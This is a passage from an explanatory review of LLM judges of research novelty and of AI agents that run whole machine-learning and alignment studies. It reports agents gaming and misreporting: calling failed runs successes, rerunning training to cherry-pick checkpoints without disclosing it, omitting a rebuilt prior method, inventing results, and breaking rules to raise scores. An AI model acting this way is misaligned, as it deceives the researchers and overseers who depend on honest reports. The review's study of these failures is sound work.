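In a follow-up, *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) tested six more models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The best macro-F1 was 17.1, and nearly all the models again avoided the extreme scores. The team suspected that the models' internal computations contained more information about an idea's novelty than their scores reflected. They had a model reason about the idea without giving a score, then took its hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally, at the last token of its reasoning. A simple classifier trained on the human scores predicted the novelty score from that list, and the model then wrote an explanation to fit the prediction.

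This raised macro-F1 by a relative 22% on average over the best rival method for each model, but the resulting scores ranged only from 20.0 to 25.2. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it works only with open-weight models. It is less clear whether the reasoning produced the extra information, because a classifier that used the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning already averaged 20.0 across the nine models, compared with 22.3 at the last token.

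Bao and colleagues found the same avoidance of extremes in other sciences when they asked model judges to rate hypotheses that preprint authors had already rated. The judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, and urging them to use extreme scores increased the spread by only 0.33 points. Compressed scores can still rank ideas correctly, but no judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the authors' ratings on any question.

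### The same ideas under different prompts

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) at the research institute Ai2 and several universities studied how much a judge's set-up affects its verdicts. Conference acceptance is a poor label for novelty because a strong paper can be accepted without being very original, as Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* explains. The team therefore searched ICLR 2026 reviews for explicit remarks about originality. They collected 154 ideas from highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed, and 145 from poorly rated papers with the opposite pattern. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, given only a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the 154 from highly rated papers.

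Six judges then picked the more novel idea in each pair. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with a tie counting as half right, so guessing would score 50. The last two columns show results for short prompts, one of which states that conference reviewers found one idea in the pair novel and the other not.

| Judge | Human pairs, detailed rubric | Human and generated, detailed rubric | Human and generated, told of reviewers' verdict | Human and generated, asked only which is novel |
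|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 57 | 66 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82 | 72 | 96 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83 | 88 | 100 | 86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 87 | 67 | 83 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 77 | 84 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 81 | 95 | 46 |

Removing the mention of reviewers from the prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from nearly perfect to slightly worse than guessing. The drop is 52.6 points if ties count as wrong. Its verdicts differed between the two prompts on 56% of the pairs, so the judge was unstable whether or not the labels are right.

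The prompt that mentions reviewers probably works because it makes the judge's task easier, since the judge can look for the idea that resembles a successful conference paper without deciding what "novel" means. The prompts had the same effects after the team rewrote all the ideas in one format to remove differences in style, but differences in content would remain. A laboratory can't safely use this prompt on its own ideas, because reviewers haven't seen them and both ideas in a pair may be old.

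Five of the six judges did worse when one idea in each pair came from a model. This seems to be partly because generated ideas often combine known methods in ways that sound original. When the team deleted the rubric's warnings, including the one against crediting such combinations, every judge lost between 5 and 13 points on these pairs, but at most about 3 on pairs of human ideas. Chen and colleagues likewise found that models mostly propose combining existing work. To check whether the judges did worse because some generated ideas really were more novel, a computer science professor spent about five hours on 30 pairs, 25 of which Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

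Instability matters most when developers use a judge to show that a new idea generator beats an old one. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models of the same family and found that changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. Prompt changes also moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points, enough to create or remove an apparent improvement.

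### Research questions that judges and experts rank differently

A full proposal mixes novelty with feasibility and method, which makes disagreements hard to interpret. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) therefore looks only at research questions. For its benchmark, RQ-Bench, language models reconstructed 1,434 questions that 746 computer science papers had set out to answer. The researchers then gave six models the earlier papers behind each question and had each write five questions of its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro acted as judges.

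In a blind test on 50 cases, two experts and both judges compared the authors' question with the best of GPT-5.5's five, and chose the less obvious one:

| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The judges' figures overstate their preference because they compare the highest of five scores with a single score. If a judge scored all six questions at random, without ties, one of the model's five would score highest 83% of the time. The experts' verdicts are therefore stronger evidence. The two experts mostly rejected the questions that had looked best, although they agreed with each other in only 60% of cases.

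The experts complained that many of the model's questions were narrow and stayed too close to one background paper. The judges could detect this when the team asked about it directly, and found the authors' question less tied to its sources in 82% and 90% of cases, but they didn't take it into account when they rated novelty. When the team changed the instructions so that Gemini wrote broader questions, Gemini as judge gave them lower originality scores. Adding a separate question about narrowness to the rubric might correct part of this.

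Scoring the questions side by side also made the judges more favourable to the models. Both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question less obvious than the authors' in 27% of cases when they scored each question alone, and in 49% when they saw all six together.

### Weak proposals and the filtering formula

A new idea can still have a research plan that couldn't test it. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked whether models notice such flaws before anyone runs an experiment. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments from 1,099 ICLR submissions, leaving out the results. Reviewers had rated the soundness of 641 papers high and 458 low, and the team excluded papers with scores in between.

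With a standard prompt, 12 models approved an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, those averages fell to 36% and 20%.

The filtering formula shows what these rates would do to a pool of 10,000 ideas of which 1% are good:

| Judge | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved | Good ideas accepted | Bad ideas accepted | Good share of accepted |
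|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, standard prompt | 74.0% | 91.8% | 92 | 7,326 | 1.2% |
| Average, strict prompt | 19.9% | 36.2% | 36 | 1,970 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 35.4% | 74.6% | 75 | 3,505 | 2.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 27.8% | 66.4% | 66 | 2,752 | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, strict prompt | 4.4% | 16.8% | 17 | 436 | 3.7% |

The standard prompt barely improves on choosing at random. The strict prompt saves a laboratory from running more than 5,000 bad projects, but it rejects nearly two thirds of the good ideas, and about 98% of the ideas it accepts are still bad. At a sensitivity of 36%, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.4% for most of the accepted ideas to be good.

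The strict prompt made Claude Opus 4.6 a more balanced judge, but it led GPT-5.4, the most balanced judge under the standard prompt, to reject every proposal. A developer would therefore need to set the strictness separately for each model, as with Iyengar's passing scores for reward models.

The reviewers had read full papers and may have marked down soundness because of disappointing results. The team therefore had machine-learning researchers label 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that were weak by these labels.

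The rates may be too pessimistic for a pool of raw machine-generated ideas, which probably contains cruder mistakes than conference submissions do. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. So a model judge can probably remove the worst candidates easily, and the low-probability errors that remain will mostly be plausible ones.

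### Whether judges prefer probable text

If a judge gives higher ratings to text to which it assigns high probability (low perplexity), it will tend to mark down unusual ideas for the same reason that the generator rarely produces them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reported that model judges rated low-perplexity text higher than human raters did, whether or not the judges had written it. The paper suggested that this explains self-preference, the tendency of some models to overrate their own output.

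More recently, Awuni and colleagues found that judges supported answers from their own model family about 6.7 percentage points more than other judges did, although no judge rated its own answers. The judges found these answers more predictable, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for answers from other families. When the team adjusted for this difference, the estimated family preference shrank by 61%. This doesn't show that predictability caused the preference, since answers from one family share other features too.

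Other results suggest that probability is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable outputs, judges still clearly favoured their own on a programming benchmark, but hardly at all on a health benchmark. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found only modest correlations, about −0.3 to −0.4, between perplexity and preference when a judge compared answers in different languages.

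None of these experiments used research ideas, so it is uncertain how much the preference harms unusual ideas. Even a small penalty could matter when a laboratory selects only the top of a large pool. If scores follow a normal distribution and the laboratory keeps the top 1%, lowering an idea's score by 0.3 standard deviations cuts its chance of selection from 1% to about 0.4%. The penalty would remove some low-probability errors but, like tail-cutting in sampling, it would also discard novel ideas.

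A judge with this preference may also call familiar ideas novel. Bao and colleagues had two judges rate the novelty of the scientists' hypotheses and the models'. DeepSeek-R1 gave the models' hypotheses an average of 7.30 out of 9 and the scientists' 6.20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Nobody has tested whether predictability explains this gap. In Sternlicht's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the worst at recognising that its own ideas were less novel, which fits self-preference, but Claude Opus 4.6, from the same company, was the best.

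Ranking ideas by perplexity, with the most surprising counted as the most novel, doesn't work either. Bao and colleagues tested perplexity and several related measures on pairs of hypotheses that a scientist had rated differently for novelty, and the accuracy of every measure in identifying the more novel one was close to chance.

### Expert ratings and literature searches

Some changes to the judge help. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges score several separate qualities. Training on expert ratings looks more promising. Schopf and colleagues trained a classifier this way, and Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on ratings from their survey. The Qwen model beat the best existing judges by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists more than reviewers usually agree with each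 other. But such judges still learn experts' opinions of untested ideas, and Si and colleagues found that those opinions only weakly predicted the results of finished projects.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges do better when they search the literature first. In Bao's study, the judge that agreed best with scientists was OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, the one that searched the web. In Sternlicht's study, adding five abstracts of related papers raised the accuracy of two Claude judges by about 11 points on pairs with generated ideas, but didn't significantly help the other judges with reported results. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited searches, did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts and cost ten times as much. On soundness, a judge that consulted the literature approved 66% of weak proposals even at the strictest setting that Ho and colleagues report.

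Retrieved papers can also mislead a judge. In one of Sternlicht's examples, a judge correctly labelled a combination of two concepts novel, then changed its verdict when given one paper on each concept, although neither paper combined them. In another, the judge first identified an idea as a collection of known parts, then labelled it novel when the retrieved papers didn't contain the same collection.

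*NOVA-Test* uses literature search to reject ideas. Each hypothesis must pass a comparison with the closest earlier work and include a plan for proving it wrong. A later audit labelled 10 of its 12 hypotheses plausibly novel, against 3 of 12 from a generator that had only searched the literature. Twelve hypotheses is a very small sample, and selecting them with one novelty check should help them pass another. Still, unlike a judge that only gives a score of 4 out of 5, one that has to name the closest earlier paper gives a person something specific to read.

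## Agents that run whole machine-learning studies

An agent that can write code and use rented computers can run a proposed experiment, whereas a judge that only reads the proposal has to guess the result. Since 2025, several teams have had agents take a machine-learning question through to a finished paper. A filter can then use the code, logs and data, which are easier to check than a plan. But the same agent usually runs the experiments and writes them up, and agents have often presented failed or empty results as discoveries.

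### Four ideas and one paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes running four research ideas through a chain of six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents formed each idea by combining two published papers, planned the experiments and judged the results. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, did the coding and most of the writing. Three of the four ideas failed.

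One of the failures was an idea for planning under uncertainty. The agents proposed connecting a planner that searches a tree of possible actions to a learned model of a world where the same action can have different outcomes, and training the two together. Two specialists thought the idea was worth pursuing but warned that it would be hard to build. The training run completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, and the experiment no longer tested the idea. The test world, a small grid of slippery ice, was also too easy. The new method and the baseline both avoided nearly every catastrophe, so the comparison could not show that either was better. The experiment also used only one random seed, so it could not have separated a small difference from luck.

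In this case, the agent that evaluated the output noticed both the swapped method and the uninformative test. Elsewhere, agents declared success despite obvious failures, such as runs with placeholder rewards, and described their work in drafts as the first of its kind. Trehan and Chopra attribute this partly to the evaluating agent reading a summary from the agent that ran the experiment instead of the raw logs. They suspect that training on human ratings also encourages optimistic reports, but they did not test this.

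The remaining idea was to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its rules, by checking whether the model's sampled answers disagree with each other. When this didn't work either, the agents investigated and found that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, so the detector wrongly classifies the conversation as harmless. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors, accepted the resulting paper along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. The project needed no model training, so its bugs were easier to fix. People still chose the idea, noticed faulty output that the agents had missed, and toned down the claims.

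### Two questions from unpublished papers

Acceptance at a conference is weak evidence that a system does good research. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits five such papers has a 67% chance of getting at least one accepted.

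In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions and had the submissions' authors, who had already spent months on those questions, grade the agents' papers. The submissions were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was whether developers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Neither question had a single score to improve, unlike the tasks on which agents have already beaten people, including one in alignment research. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional computing time for experiments.

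The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help. The authors still rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The traits looked hand-picked, the training data were small, and one measure was possibly circular. In the alarm paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent offered a different alarm that beat two published methods on artificial data, but on real data the alarm's score for recognising harmful changes fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. Nguyen also found little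 that went beyond earlier work, and both reviewers found the papers very hard to read.

Hasty rejection of ideas was a bigger problem than a shortage of them at the start. Both authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so rejecting these quickly left them with the least interesting ones.

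Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of working, and a small experiment shows an improvement for 30% of ideas that work and 5% of ideas that don't. A negative result then lowers the chance that the idea works only to 42%. An agent that drops every idea after one negative result would discard about 70% of the novel ideas that work, mistaking them for errors.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which did not help much. Across about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it named many of the flaws that the authors later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejects two bad papers may reject good ones too.

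The sample is tiny, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The task also required a paper, so an agent with no good result could not just report that it had failed. The core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw much the same failures, although this agent found a real dataset and used its whole budget in just over two days.

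### An invention test with a hidden answer

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI measured the gain and compared it with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed method that the models had never seen. SDPO trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

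On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training considerably, and at equal training time the part that counted achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Even this improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that were part of Sol's knowledge. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Because scores vary by chance between runs, this can make even a useless method look like an improvement. Both models acknowledged in their transcripts that it would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The write-ups also gave long descriptions of new mechanisms that had little effect, and barely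 acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A reader who saw only the write-ups would have mistaken two errors for novel ideas.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. Astra got the highest score in the test by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, stopped after several negative experiments, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Neither model matched the original paper's result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

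The comparison is harsh in that SDPO is a published success, whereas most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A fairer baseline would be several human teams with the same budget and no knowledge of SDPO, some of which might also achieve 15% or less.

The evidence on whether agents report their results honestly is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues read their agents' logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Their agents started with attractive claims but withdrew them when the evidence went against them, and GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative finding in that study. The same model inflated its results for Epoch AI, and the difference between the tasks may explain why. An agent writing a paper can succeed by reporting that nothing worked, but an agent told to beat a baseline can't. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

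### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment so far let agents check each other's work. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* on 19 November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes its results in detail. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies with code and data, mostly about small open-weight language models. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

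Some of the agents' habits were better than those of human researchers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents posted a total of 32 corrections to their own claims before publishing. Only 22.6% of the studies reported that their main hypothesis was supported. When agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, they got the same result for every claim they tested.

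That kind of audit catches wrong arithmetic but not a broken experiment. In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as referees, which produced 1,408 reviews for under four cents each. During a pause in refereeing, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious flaw in each. One script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Recomputing the accuracy from the original saved outputs would have confirmed the 91.7% and missed the leak.

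Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. If these referees rejected every draft they raised this objection to, they would accept 38% of corrected drafts and 31% of broken ones. In a pool where 10% of drafts are sound, only about 12% of the drafts they accepted would be sound.

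The referees' criticisms were still useful as suggestions for tests, but someone had to run code to find out which ones identified real problems. A guest editor wrote scripts to test 276 of the criticisms against the studies' own data. The study's main conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms (49%) and in 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones (20%).

The agents were worst at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect, the same mistake that led the alarm agent to its sweeping conclusion. At one point agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The fault looked like a discovery, and rerunning the plotting code would have reproduced it exactly.

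### How new the society's work was

In the preprint's blind comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and matched human preprints from the same months on a 10-point scale. The agent studies scored about two points higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 points lower for significance.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. According to Maier, however, their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured replication process, and the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints. The agents' high marks for careful claims are hard to reconcile with the agent journal, which flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions.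 Both sets of judges read text without running code, so neither verdict is very reliable. The small novelty gap in favor of humans is also uncertain, because other model judges have rated models' ideas as more novel than human ones.

The gap was much larger in a comparison of 125 agent studies with 166 conference papers on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones:

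| | Agent studies | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves and then stopped. Selection explains part of the gap between these studies and human conference papers, since conferences reject most submissions and favour new methods that work, while the agents' server published everything and gave negative results equal credit. Comparing the agent studies with all human submissions on the topic would probably show a smaller gap. The gap seems unlikely to disappear, though, because even where agents and humans asked the same question, only the humans turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

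More communication between agents might not help. In controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader and explored less. Letting agents choose their own questions hasn't solved the problem either. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose the questions for five papers, and AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality, though these reviewers also read only the text.

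### Which errors each check misses

Running the code catches leaked answers, overwritten failures and conclusions that depend on one arbitrary choice. It does not catch a rediscovery, because a copy of an old method runs as well as a new one. It can also miss a mistake that appears in both the original code and the checking script, and such shared mistakes are likely when the same model wrote both. Nor does it help when an agent drops a good idea after a weak test, because that leaves no claim to check.

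Comparing an agent's score with a hidden human result is a good way to expose a method that does nothing, provided that someone also checks for lucky reruns. But a high score can come from memory, as Astra's did, and each hidden paper stops being useful once newer models have trained on it. The comparison would also undervalue a method whose benefits the benchmark doesn't measure, such as one that was no more accurate but much easier to understand.

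The original authors are best placed to notice a conclusion that doesn't follow, an unconvincing experiment or reliance on earlier work. They are less likely to find a bug or an unreported rerun if they read only the paper. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and found five cases in which a subordinate agent had invented or misreported results, all of which the main agent had already corrected. Authors may also reject a good approach because it differs from their own. With two clearly bad papers, the study could not measure how often that happens.

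These checks would work best together, but expert review is slow. At one study a day, an expert would need about four working years to review the society's 936 studies. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had the same problem after running groups of agents for a few weeks on optimization theory and physical science. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but they estimate a full review would take them months and don't yet know how much of the work is new. They also warn that a limitation measured on one model may not apply to the next. Better agents may soon make fewer of the mistakes described here, but they will also produce more studies for people to review.

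## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

When agents produce more research than people can review, much of it can be checked with an automatic score. Most alignment research has no such score, but Anthropic's researchers call the problems that do "outcome-gradable". In two studies published in 2026, teams from Anthropic and its fellowship programme gave outcome-gradable alignment problems to groups of Claude agents, which scored well above what people had achieved. The teams also tracked how varied the agents' ideas were and tested whether the winning methods worked elsewhere. In the second study, the researchers tried allowing only surprising ideas.

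### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first study is about how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers can't yet test this directly, so they use a small model in place of the person and a larger one in place of the advanced system. The small model, the teacher, labels examples and makes many mistakes. The larger model, the student, is trained on those labels. The aim is for the student to do better than the teacher by using what it learned in its original training.

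Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 75%, then the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The team then started nine agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.6 in its own isolated workspace. The agents could propose ideas, write code and train models in any order. They shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and sent predictions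 to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The whole effort cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison is somewhat generous to the agents. Two people worked seven eight-hour days, or about 110 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time, and they were tuning known methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they wanted, so the winning score, picked from many, includes some luck. But luck probably explains little of such a large gap, because the winning method later did almost as well on a dataset that the agents hadn't used to develop it.

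### Overlap density

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but they call a few of them alien. Their example is a method named overlap density, which reached a PGR of 0.75. It decides which of the teacher's labels the student should train on:

1. The student, before any training on the task, turns each example into an embedding.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict the teacher's labels from the embeddings. The method then checks how well each label agrees with the prediction of a classifier that did not train on that example.
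3. The method finds the examples with the most similar embeddings and counts how many have the same label.
4. It measures how close these neighbours are, and favours examples in crowded regions.
5. It favours examples on which the teacher was moderately sure, ideally giving its answer a probability of about 89%.
6. It combines the four scores, keeps the top half of the examples with both labels equally represented, and trains the student only on those.

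Suppose the teacher labels ten very similar pairs of answers and prefers the more detailed answer in nine of them. The tenth label is probably a slip, and it will score badly because it disagrees with its neighbours. The student's embeddings help find mistakes that the teacher missed. Like majority voting, the method works best when mistakes are scattered. If the teacher had wrongly preferred the more detailed answer in all ten pairs, the labels would agree with each other and the method would probably keep them.

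The strangest part is that the agent preferred labels on which the teacher was moderately confident, reasoning that a very confident teacher may be relying on a superficial shortcut. It would seem more natural to keep the labels the teacher is surest about, as one of the human-tuned methods did. Another agent took that more natural approach, training the student first on the most confident half of the labels and then on all of them, and reached 0.68.

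The term "overlap density" predates the experiment. Changho Shin, John Cooper and Frederic Sala used it in a 2024 paper on the same problem to describe how many examples contain both an easy pattern that the weak model can learn and a harder one that only the strong model can. The agent's way of scoring examples may still be new, but the method looks more like a development of published work than like an alien idea.

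### How the agents' ideas converged

The team gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. It also ran nine agents without directions. These agents soon settled on a few approaches, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score, although according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) this was still almost triple the human baseline.

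To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas into 11 families. They computed the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working on each family at a given time. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If six of them use self-training and the other three use one family each, it is 1.4 bits, and if all nine use self-training, it is zero. The entropy fell quickly in the group without directions and stayed high in the group with them. However, there was only one group of each kind, and the agents within a group read each other's findings, so the comparison has closer to two independent observations than eighteen.

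The same model produced varied ideas once each agent had a direction, so the narrow range was not caused by a limit on what the model could propose. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that groups of agents generating research proposals lose variety mainly because of how the agents are connected and influence one another, not because of any weakness in the models.

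In early trials, the team had Claude generate a large pool of specific ideas for the agents to carry out, but scores improved much less than when the agents developed ideas as they worked. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and further rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded well founded also failed in practice, much as the model-written proposals did when Si and colleagues had researchers carry them out. Because the agents had committed to such ideas at the start, they wasted computing time that they could have redirected after the first bad results.

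Agents that choose their own next step can also use more information than a score. An evolutionary search uses only scores to decide which ideas to develop. If an unstable training run gives a good idea a score below zero, the search may abandon it. An agent can read the training log, find that a setting was wrong, correct it and rerun the experiment. This sometimes lets it tell a bad idea from a good idea that was badly tested. Wen and colleagues base these observations on development logs, however, not on controlled tests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied often gave up on an idea after one weak experiment.

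Researchers outside Anthropic have measured a similar narrowing. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit the code for four tasks, such as training a small model, and kept each edit that improved a score. Over 500 rounds, the model continued to change different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the gains on the score that guided the search were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests.

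He and colleagues then made the software favour neglected kinds of edit, reject near-repeats, and undo changes when the two sets of gains diverged too much. This reduced the loss of variety by 69%, and a larger share of the gains carried over to tests the software had never used. Because the remedy combined three measures, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the extra variety.

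### Transfer to other data and to production

Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and tested them on mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could tune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

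The team also tried one method in Anthropic's production training, using Claude Sonnet 4 and data on which chat answers people found helpful. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from the untrained student's preference, and corrects the labels accordingly. In the production data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these preferences badly, since they only had the model choose between A and B in a single token.

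Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full report says the method used had a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work in production.

These results make the 0.97 weaker evidence of a general discovery about supervision. The agents were good at finding methods that suited particular models and data. Testing on new questions from the same field did not always reveal this, because some ideas that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code datasets also did well on the separate test data. Wen and colleagues recommend developing methods on several datasets at once and then testing them on entirely new ones.

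### Ten alignment failures

The second study followed much of this advice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten common faults of language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of published methods that other agents had compiled.

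Before each experiment, an agent described its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents were not allowed to use answers from Claude or any larger model as training data, so they couldn't copy Claude's behaviour into the small model.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

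closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, it scores zero.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which is exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants). For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team then ran behavioural audits, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invents scenarios to provoke the fault and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The selected methods made the models safer in almost all the audits, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In both studies, some agents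 tried to raise their scores by breaking the rules. The researchers excluded the attempts they caught, including 39 of the 1,601 methods in the second study.

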